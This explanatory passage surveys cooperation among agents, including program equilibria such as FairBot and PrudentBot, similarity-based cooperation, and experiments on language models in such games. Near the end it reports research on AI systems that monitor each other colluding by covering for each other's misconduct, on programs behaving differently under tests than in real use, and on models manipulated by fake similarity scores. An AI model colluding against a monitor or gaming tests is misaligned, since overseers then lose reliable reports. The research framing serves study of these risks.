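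Paying dues also conflicts with one of the stricter senses of "unexploitable". A newcomer has to risk cooperating alone, and established members exploit newcomers who are willing to cooperate. An agent that refuses ever to be the sole cooperator could not join such a community in good standing.

People may also tamper with their records without changing their names. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who can erase entries. At intermediate lifespans, they can sustain some cooperation if defecting is more tempting against cooperators than against defectors, but none if it is more tempting against defectors. Clark and colleagues found the opposite for records that nobody can alter.

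Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out poorer people who would have cooperated. The other is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Members can then trust newcomers who have such an identifier and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't. A newcomer can still cheat in the first encounter, but can't escape the consequences by coming back under another name.

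## Programs that read each other's code

Records of past behavior deter an agent from cheating only if it has future encounters to lose, so they don't protect against a newcomer who plans to trade once and disappear. But if both traders are computer programs, each may be able to read the other's code before acting and respond to what it finds, even in a single encounter.

Suppose each trader writes a program to play one Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither trader gains by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are an example, but in some equilibria both programs cooperate.

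### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its partner's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", described it again in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself, so it is never the sole cooperator. When two CliqueBots play, each trader earns 3. A trader who submitted a different program would earn at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Against a permanent defector, CliqueBot earns 1, whereas tit-for-tat earns slightly less because it cooperates in the first round.

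But hardly any partner counts as a copy. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra space or comment, or if one is written "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other has the same rule in the opposite order. An author can add a list of approved programs, but it can include only programs the author already knows about.

Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies these games, describes an early tournament in which many programs searched their partner's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

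### Cooperating when there is a proof

A better test would depend on the partner's behavior rather than the exact text of its code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. It uses proof because two programs that each ran the other's code and copied the result would simulate each other forever.

If everything provable from the axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner does too. The possible payoffs to FairBot and its partner are therefore 3 and 3, 5 and 0, or 1 and 1. FairBot always earns at least 1 and at least as much as its partner, and its partner never earns more than 3. FairBot is therefore unexploitable in all four senses in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

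FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. Each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, all got the answer wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that a proof system that can prove the conditional statement "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. This is surprising because it means a consistent system can't prove that conditional for every statement, though one might expect a trustworthy system to do so. For example, if P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind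 can prove its own consistency.

Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If P has a proof, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning uses only the definitions of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both programs find one and cooperate.

The theorem can seem like magic, but its proof is short. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

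1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of P.
3. If P has a proof, both FairBots cooperate, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if L has a proof, then P. But that statement is L, so L now has a proof, and by step 2 so does P.

Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots can cooperate without being identical, even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms.

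Nobody could run FairBot as described, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch's version examines only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. With this limit, the argument that two FairBots cooperate might fail, because each step makes the proof longer. Critch therefore proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Roughly, suppose a single proof shows, for every *k*, that P(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof within some limit, and suppose this limit grows fast enough with *k*. Then P(*k*) has a proof for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots therefore cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ, and both defect if the limits are too small.

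It also matters that FairBot looks for proof of cooperation rather than proof of defection. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because the same argument with the two actions exchanged lets them prove that both will defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that when the trusting program meets FairBot with the same limit on proof length, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the trusting program. The same exchange turns any proof that one program is looking for into an equally long proof that the other is looking for, so the two searches succeed or fail together and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates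 with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. It earns 5 only because it cannot prove that its partner will cooperate.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner cooperates with PrudentBot and that its partner defects against a program that always defects. The first condition ensures that PrudentBot is never the sole cooperator. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

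The second condition needs a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against a permanent defector because no proof exists that the defector will cooperate. But the ordinary axioms cannot rule out such a proof, since inconsistent axioms would prove everything. PrudentBot therefore also assumes that the ordinary axioms are consistent when it checks this condition.

To distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, a program also needs some test involving a third program. Both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with them, so a program that considers only how its partner will treat it cannot tell them apart.

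Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus. Someone with a cold could "cooperate" with the virus by infecting friends, and the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to return the favour. The example is persuasive mainly because people don't care what happens to a virus. It is much less persuasive if the unconditional cooperator is acting for another person. Such a program is a willing partner, like the unconditional cooperators that CAPRI exploits. When PrudentBot defects against it, PrudentBot gains 2 and its partner loses 3. This defection counts against PrudentBot's cooperativeness and adds no security, because FairBot has the same guarantees without it.

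Exploiting an unconditional cooperator may also be bad strategy. Oesterheld described to Filan a player who picks at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Anyone who exploits the first program loses the cooperation of the second. An unconditional cooperator submitted by an expert may therefore be part of a test. Filan replied that some people who enter real tournaments write bad programs, and Oesterheld agreed that an entrant who wants to win should mostly try to exploit those programs.

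No program can do best against every partner. Barasz and colleagues point out that, for any program, somebody could write a partner that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Simulating the partner

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduces ε-grounded FairBot, a program that makes simulation work without proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move.

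When two copies meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. The chain ends at each level with probability ε, so the chance that it is still going after *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The program at the end of the chain cooperates and every program before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate with certainty.

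The program does no better against a permanent defector than an agent that cooperates blindly with probability ε. It earns P − ε(P − S) = 1 − ε, the lowest payoff any partner can force on it, and the defector earns 1 + 4ε. These are tit-for-tat's payoffs in a repeated game, with ε in place of 1 − δ, because, as Oesterheld explains, cooperating outright corresponds to tit-for-tat's opening move and copying the simulated partner corresponds to copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3, so here ε must be at most 1/3.

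Traders usually can't choose how long their relationship will last, but a programmer can choose ε. A smaller ε takes more computing time: cutting the loss from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average number of simulations from 19 to 99. Oesterheld suggested to Filan, however, that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

| Program | With a copy | Against a permanent defector | With an unconditional cooperator |
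|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 1 − ε | 3 |

Only one of two simulating programs needs a positive ε. If the other sets its ε to zero, the chain of simulations still ends and both cooperate, and the program with ε at zero would lose nothing to a defector. If both set ε to zero, the simulations never end, so at least one program must sometimes cooperate first, as in repeated play.

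FairBot avoids this loss, but it depends on proofs. Researchers have looked for a program that avoids it by prediction alone. In one idealised version of the problem, programs can consult an oracle that gives the probability *p* that their partner will cooperate. If two programs simply match that probability, any value of *p* is consistent, including zero. If each cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise matches *p*, then

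*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*

and the only solution is *p* = 1. The ε rules out mutual defection, but it is also what a defector can exploit.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a version that cooperates with a probability ε higher than its partner's, and notes that it is not a best response to itself. A partner that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation in return and earns 3 + 2ε. It is an open question whether any predictive program can be guaranteed to cooperate with itself and never lose even ε on average.

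### Which programs cooperate with one another

These programs would be of limited use if each cooperated only with programs of the same type. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) compared FairBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and a program that Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed in 2022. That program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its partner's. The proof is trivial when the partner is a copy of the program, because both halves of the implication are then the same statement.

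All four programs cooperate with one another, and every pair of them is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. For example, FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, whether or not it simulates. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

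PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded program, which sometimes cooperates with a permanent defector and so fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld replaces that test with a weaker one, which requires the partner to defect against a permanent defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate as long as θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

Traders who chose quite different methods could therefore still cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand. The exception is CliqueBot, which defects against all four, as they do against it.

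Even programs that reason by proof can fail to cooperate with some willing partners. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot-like programs whose cooperation depends on longer and longer chains of assumptions about consistency. They consider programs that decide only by what they can prove about how their partner acts towards them and towards simpler programs. Any such program that defects against a permanent defector will fail to cooperate with any member of the series beyond some point. It can read its partner's code, but it can draw only limited conclusions from it.

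### Simulation with more than two players

Simulation may never finish when there are three players. A program that simulates both of its partners with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and so does each of those. If ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers until it reaches one below ε. It passes shortened versions of the same sequence to the programs it simulates, so they all stop at the same number. The simulations then resemble earlier rounds of a repeated game, and a program can respond to everything that happened in them. If the programs also store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time stays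 finite.

Programs can sustain any average payoffs that the folk theorem for repeated games allows if they all draw on the same public random sequence. They cannot always do so if each has only its own random numbers, because they may fail to punish together.

One of the paper's examples has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs each simulate it and see it defect three quarters of the time, but they use different random numbers, so they don't see it defect on the same occasions. If each hires a lawyer whenever it sees a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Otherwise the first pirate averages 13, and so overall

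(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75

This is more than the 10 for cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that no other response by the two programs would make the defection unprofitable. With public random numbers, the two programs would see the same defections and could hire lawyers together. The paper proves that no program that works purely by simulation can recover every equilibrium without shared randomness. It remains an open question exactly which equilibria such programs can recover without it.

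### What access to code does not solve

Searching for proofs is slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues concede that even the bounded programs might need impossibly long computations. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation still works in that case, but the agent has to be able to run its partner's program many times.

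A more basic problem is that the code a trader shows may not be the code that runs. A trader could publish FairBot and then run a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The guarantees above therefore depend on a reliable way to verify which program is running, or at least on partial evidence of what it will do.

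Even when players can verify each other's code, many equilibria remain. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs, which says that players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least their security value. Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first earns 1.8 and the second 3.8. Each program defects if its partner is any program other than the expected one, so neither player gains by switching programs.

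If the 60% program meets FairBot, it defects because FairBot is not the partner it was written to cooperate with. FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects too, and each earns 1. As in repeated play, complete information does not settle how to share the gains, so the players must bargain over them.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs for these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. It first checked whether models understood strategic code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one at a time, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2%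 after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

This is a fairly good score for a model that is no longer near the frontier. But the people who wrote these strategies had no reason to mislead a reader, whereas someone writing a partner's code might. The models were also less accurate with strategies that used randomness.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each copy then saw the other's code and the results and rewrote its program, until it had written ten versions. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around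 a grid and gain a point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not outscore their opponents by much. The cooperative agents focused on defences and lost only moderately to the other two types.

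Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture was.

Code reading may not explain much of the cooperation. The programs analysed their partner's code most in the first version and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the partner's past moves. Because the game lasted ten rounds, the models had an easier way to cooperate than FairBot's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could write programs that cooperate safely in a single encounter.

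## Acting on partial knowledge of the other agent

Few agents can read a partner's code, and many have no record of its past, but they usually know something about it. A trader may notice that a stranger sounds evasive on the phone, and a program may know that its partner comes from the same company. Such evidence is sometimes misleading, and some partners have good reason to falsify it.

### How accurate the evidence must be

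Suppose a population contains two types. Defectors always defect. Conditional cooperators judge which type they are facing, are right with probability *a*, and cooperate only with partners they take for their own kind. If errors are independent, two conditional cooperators who meet each earn an average of

3*a*² + 5*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² = 1 + 3*a* − *a*²

Against a defector, a conditional cooperator that judges correctly with probability *a* earns *a* on average, because it gets 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The defector earns 5 − 4*a* on average.

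| Accuracy (*a*) | With own kind | Against a defector | The defector's payoff | Share of conditional cooperators needed for them to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 3 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 2.61 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.5% |

An agent with no information can raise its payoff with copies only by lowering its guarantee. Here both rise together as *a* increases.

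Defectors do better than conditional cooperators in any population mix if *a* is below (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63. Above that, the result depends on the mix. Conditional cooperators lose a little in every meeting with a defector, so they do better than defectors only if they meet each other often enough to make up for those losses. A lone conditional cooperator among defectors does worse than they do unless its judgment is perfect.

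When the quality of the evidence is fixed, some of the old trade-off between cooperating and avoiding exploitation remains. Suppose each type's scores follow a bell curve, and a cut-off halfway between the two curves gives 90% accuracy. An agent could raise the cut-off until it accepted only 1% of defectors. Its payoff against defectors would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, but it would then recognise only 59% of its own kind, and its payoff with them would fall from 2.89 to 2.43.

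### Dispositions that others can partly see

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of calculation. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) argued that egoists achieve less of what they want than some non-egoists do. Maximising one's own payoff works well when circumstances are fixed, as for a shopper who can't affect prices, but badly when other people adapt their choices to what they expect the egoist to do.

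In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier recommended becoming a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people expected to cooperate and defects against the rest. He assumed that people are "translucent", so others can judge their dispositions better than by chance but not perfectly. His calculation differs from the one above because he assumed that two constrained maximisers who failed to recognise each other would both defect. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), Franssen added the possibility that one accidentally exploits the other. With the payoffs used here, this strengthens Gauthier's case. It lowers the minimum accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63, because a one-sided exchange gives the pair a total of 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection.

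Franssen nevertheless thinks the argument fails. It arguably works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because that actor can take the mix of types as given and pick the better disposition. If everybody is choosing a disposition, there is no given mix, and a population in which everyone chooses to defect is also stable.

As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that it is rational to acquire the disposition and, for someone who has it, rational to act on it. A second difficulty is that by the time an agent acts, its partner has already formed an impression of it, and defecting against a cooperator would still gain 2. Anyone able to reconsider then has a reason to do so. A program that can't rewrite itself avoids this problem, but people need something to hold them to their disposition.

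The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions help trustworthy people recognise one another. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. Emotions also show in blushes, tone of voice and facial expressions, which are hard to control.

Frank also pointed out that checking takes effort. Suppose finding out for certain whether a partner is a defector lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. Checking prevents a cooperator from losing 1 whenever the partner would have defected, so it is worthwhile only if more than a tenth of the population are defectors. If nobody checks, defectors do better than cooperators and spread. All types do equally well, at 2.7 each, when a tenth of the population defects and just over half of the cooperators check. So even perfect detection may not eliminate defectors if checking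 lowers the checker's payoff.

### Mimics

Defectors can gain by copying a signal that wins cooperation. A perfect mimic is mistaken for a conditional cooperator as often as a real one is recognised, and then defects. It earns 1 + 4*a* from conditional cooperators, which is *a* + *a*² more than they earn from each other. At *a* = 0.9, the mimic earns 4.6 and they earn 2.89. The better conditional cooperators are at recognising their own kind, the more a mimic gains, so a high *a* measured before any mimics appear is weak evidence that conditional cooperators are safe from exploitation.

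Biologists know this as the green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness would do better still. Mimics don't always win, since biologists have reported green-beard genes in fire ants, social amoebae and yeast. But the signal has to be hard to fake. Frank's argument may hold for blushing, which few people can do at will, but it is much less convincing for software that can easily copy a signal.

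Testing an artificial agent beforehand has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a partner sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on all others. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't tell them from real encounters.

### Cooperating with similar agents

A signal is harder to fake if it depends directly on how the agents make their decisions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied agents that see only one number before they act, which measures how different their policies are. In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold θ, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than θ. Each agent sees

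|θ₁ − θ₂| + noise

where the noise is drawn separately for each agent, uniformly between 0 and ε. Mutual cooperation pays *G* and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets *G* + 1 and a lone cooperator 0.

Suppose ε = 1 and both thresholds are 1. The reported difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, its own agent becomes 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate, because the threshold is lower and the difference is larger. The partner's agent becomes only 10 points less likely to cooperate, because only the difference has changed for it. Defecting gains the player 1, and the partner's defection costs it *G*, so the change doesn't pay if 0.1*G* ≥ 0.2, or

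*G* ≥ 2

When this condition holds, the players are in equilibrium if they share any threshold above 0 and up to ε. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Increasing ε does no harm, since the players can raise their thresholds to match. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting is too large for full cooperation under uniform noise. When ε = 1, the players can still share a threshold of up to 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 2.56.

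Even when full cooperation is an equilibrium, a partner can hurt the agent. For example, if *G* = 3 and the agent's threshold is 1, a partner that chooses 0.5 always defects, but the agent still cooperates half the time. The agent averages 0.5, which is half its security value. The partner averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by choosing the same threshold as the agent. The policy therefore makes exploitation less profitable than cooperation, but it does not guarantee the agent its security value.

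An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also considers players who try to fake a difference of zero. If *G* = 3 and a permanent defector succeeds with probability *m*, it earns 1 + 3*m*, so cooperating is better only if *m* is below 2/3.

Similarity can also settle some disputes over terms. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. If the payoffs differed, the player who got less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The proof covers only symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, so it does not apply to players in different positions.

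Agents may not find these equilibria by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, with each network repeatedly adapting to the other. Without prior training, the pair ended at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. When the researchers trained each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, though they lost much of their initial cooperation on the way.

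### Why this is not the argument about copies

Similarity-based cooperation doesn't depend on the evidential argument, which says that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. A player chooses its threshold before anyone measures the difference, so lowering the threshold causes the partner's agent to defect more often. Even someone who counts only the causal effects of an act can accept this reasoning.

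The evidential argument concerns an agent that has already seen the score and can no longer affect its partner's move. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose both agents are planning to cooperate, and one believes that if it switches to defecting, the other will switch too with probability *b*. The first agent then expects 5 − 4*b* from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it should cooperate if *b* is at least 1/2. A causal decision theorist would defect even at *b* = 1.

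### Similarity scores shown to language models

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models respond to such scores. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, before it played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, but not at all at 100%.

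The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated because they thought it would serve their own interests. Many treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. That would be sensible if the score measured how similarly the two models play such games, so the researchers next varied what it supposedly measured.

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including exam questions, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Two of the tests compared only random die rolls or coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the scores were random. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that these scores were meaningless, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. People can make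 a similar mistake. In a study that Kundu and colleagues cite, participants were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The models also judged similarity poorly. On very difficult exam questions, their answers differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement produced almost no cooperation. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity, they achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating.

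The rates are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times, but the main weakness is clear enough. Anyone who can show one of these models a high similarity score can get it to cooperate and then defect against it. Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using similarity scores that nobody can verify.

### Partly visible code

A program may also have partial information about which code its partner is running. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each of eight possible partners. A program cooperates if the partners it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least *α*. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

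A version of FairBot that works this way can still prove how each possible partner would act, but it may be wrong about which partner it faces. It therefore loses the guarantee that it will never cooperate while its partner defects.

For each *α*, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency and remains one at every higher level. That level depends on whether the programs likely to be confused with each other are those that behave alike or those with similar code:

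| Confidence required (*α*) | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. Every population reached full cooperation at or above these levels. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled with about 20% cooperation. Programs that accept no risk (*α* = 1) can cooperate fully only when they know exactly who their partner is.

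The precise transparency levels depend on the eight programs chosen and on the assumption that programs can't find certain proofs within their length limits. Whether they can is an open mathematical question. If they can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but some low levels of transparency also do when programs are cautious.

In this paper, cooperation is undesirable because it represents what Duclaux and colleagues call collusion. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers control how much such systems can learn about one another. They expect language models to collude more as transparency between them increases,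 but tested only small programs.

Tewolde similarly argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that researchers should ask who benefits from cooperation and who it harms. But withholding accurate information may not prevent collusion, since some language models cooperated based on a random score.

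## One encounter with an unknown partner

Suppose two traders swap parcels once, know nothing about each other and will never deal again. Without a history, record, code or signal from its partner, an agent can raise its payoff when paired with copies of itself only by giving up security, as the calculation with *p* in the first section showed. It might still try to justify cooperating by making favorable assumptions about its partner.

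### Why no belief justifies cooperating

Defecting earns an agent more whichever move its partner makes, so expecting the partner to cooperate is no reason to cooperate. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating earns it 3*q* on average and defecting earns it 1 + 4*q*. Cooperating therefore earns 1 + *q* less, and this difference grows as the agent trusts its partner more.

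*CoopEval* lists three familiar remedies that fail because defecting is still the better reply every time: the players talk beforehand, one of them commits to a move and reveals it, or an outsider recommends a move to each. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) studied software agents that deliver packages for one another, and accepted that selfishness is the logical choice for agents that meet only once or a few times.

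### The Stag Hunt

Other games are less severe. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. Hares are easier to catch when the other hunter isn't after them too.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent hunts hares | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change from the Prisoner's Dilemma is that T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, has fallen from 5 to 2. Hunting stag now earns 3*q* and hunting hares 1 + *q*, so hunting stag is at least as good if

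*q* ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)] = 1/2

An agent that is 90% sure its partner will cooperate expects a payoff of 2.7 from hunting stag and 1.9 from hunting hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with the same belief expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

Hunting stag is still not secure, because the agent gets 0 if its partner hunts hares, and it could have guaranteed itself 1. But the partner then gets 2 instead of 3, so it doesn't gain by letting the agent down. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if the partner is likely enough to cooperate, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it always gives the agent less than defecting would. The worse the outcome of hunting stag alone, the more likely the partner's cooperation has to be. If a lone stag hunter got −4 instead of 0, *q*, the probability that the partner cooperates, would have to be at least 5/6.

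Talking can help here, because a hunter who promises to hunt stag and is believed does better by keeping the promise, unlike a trader, who does better by breaking it. The promise still doesn't prove that the hunter will hunt stag, since someone who plans to hunt hares also prefers the other hunter to chase the stag and so has reason to make the same promise.

### Letting a mediator play

If the players can't get better information, they may be able to change the game. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes a mediator that can play on behalf of anyone who asks it to but cannot force anyone to take part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, this gives:

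| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating earns as much as defecting against a partner that cooperates or defects on its own, and 2 more against a partner that also delegates. It is therefore at least as good as defecting whatever the agent believes about its partner, and better if there is any chance that the partner will delegate. An agent that delegates always earns at least 1, never earns less than its partner, never cooperates alone and never lets its partner earn more than 3, so it is unexploitable in all four senses. It is also cooperative, because it earns 3 with a copy of itself. The players still know nothing about each other, but the mediator acts based on who has delegated.

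Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out in *Group Dominant Strategies* that the two players can't do better by deviating together either. They also show that the Prisoner's Dilemma is almost the only game in which a mediator can achieve this by knowing only who has delegated. In most other games, the mediator would also have to see the moves of players who don't delegate.

The mediator in the table exploits a partner that cooperates on its own. A mediator that could see the partner's move might cooperate in return, giving both players 3. But against such a partner, the agent would earn more by defecting than by delegating, so delegating would no longer always be its best choice.

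Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as *CoopEval* notes, because a player gains nothing by delegating if the other is certain not to.

Groups are harder to protect. Suppose three players each have 1 unit to keep or put into a common pot, which grows by 80% before they share it equally. If all three contribute, each gets 1.8. If one stays out and the mediator contributes for the other two, those two get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would get by keeping their money. But the outsider gets 2.2, more than the 1.8 from joining. To remove this incentive, the mediator must threaten to contribute nothing unless everyone delegates, and then one player who never delegates can deprive the other two of their gain.

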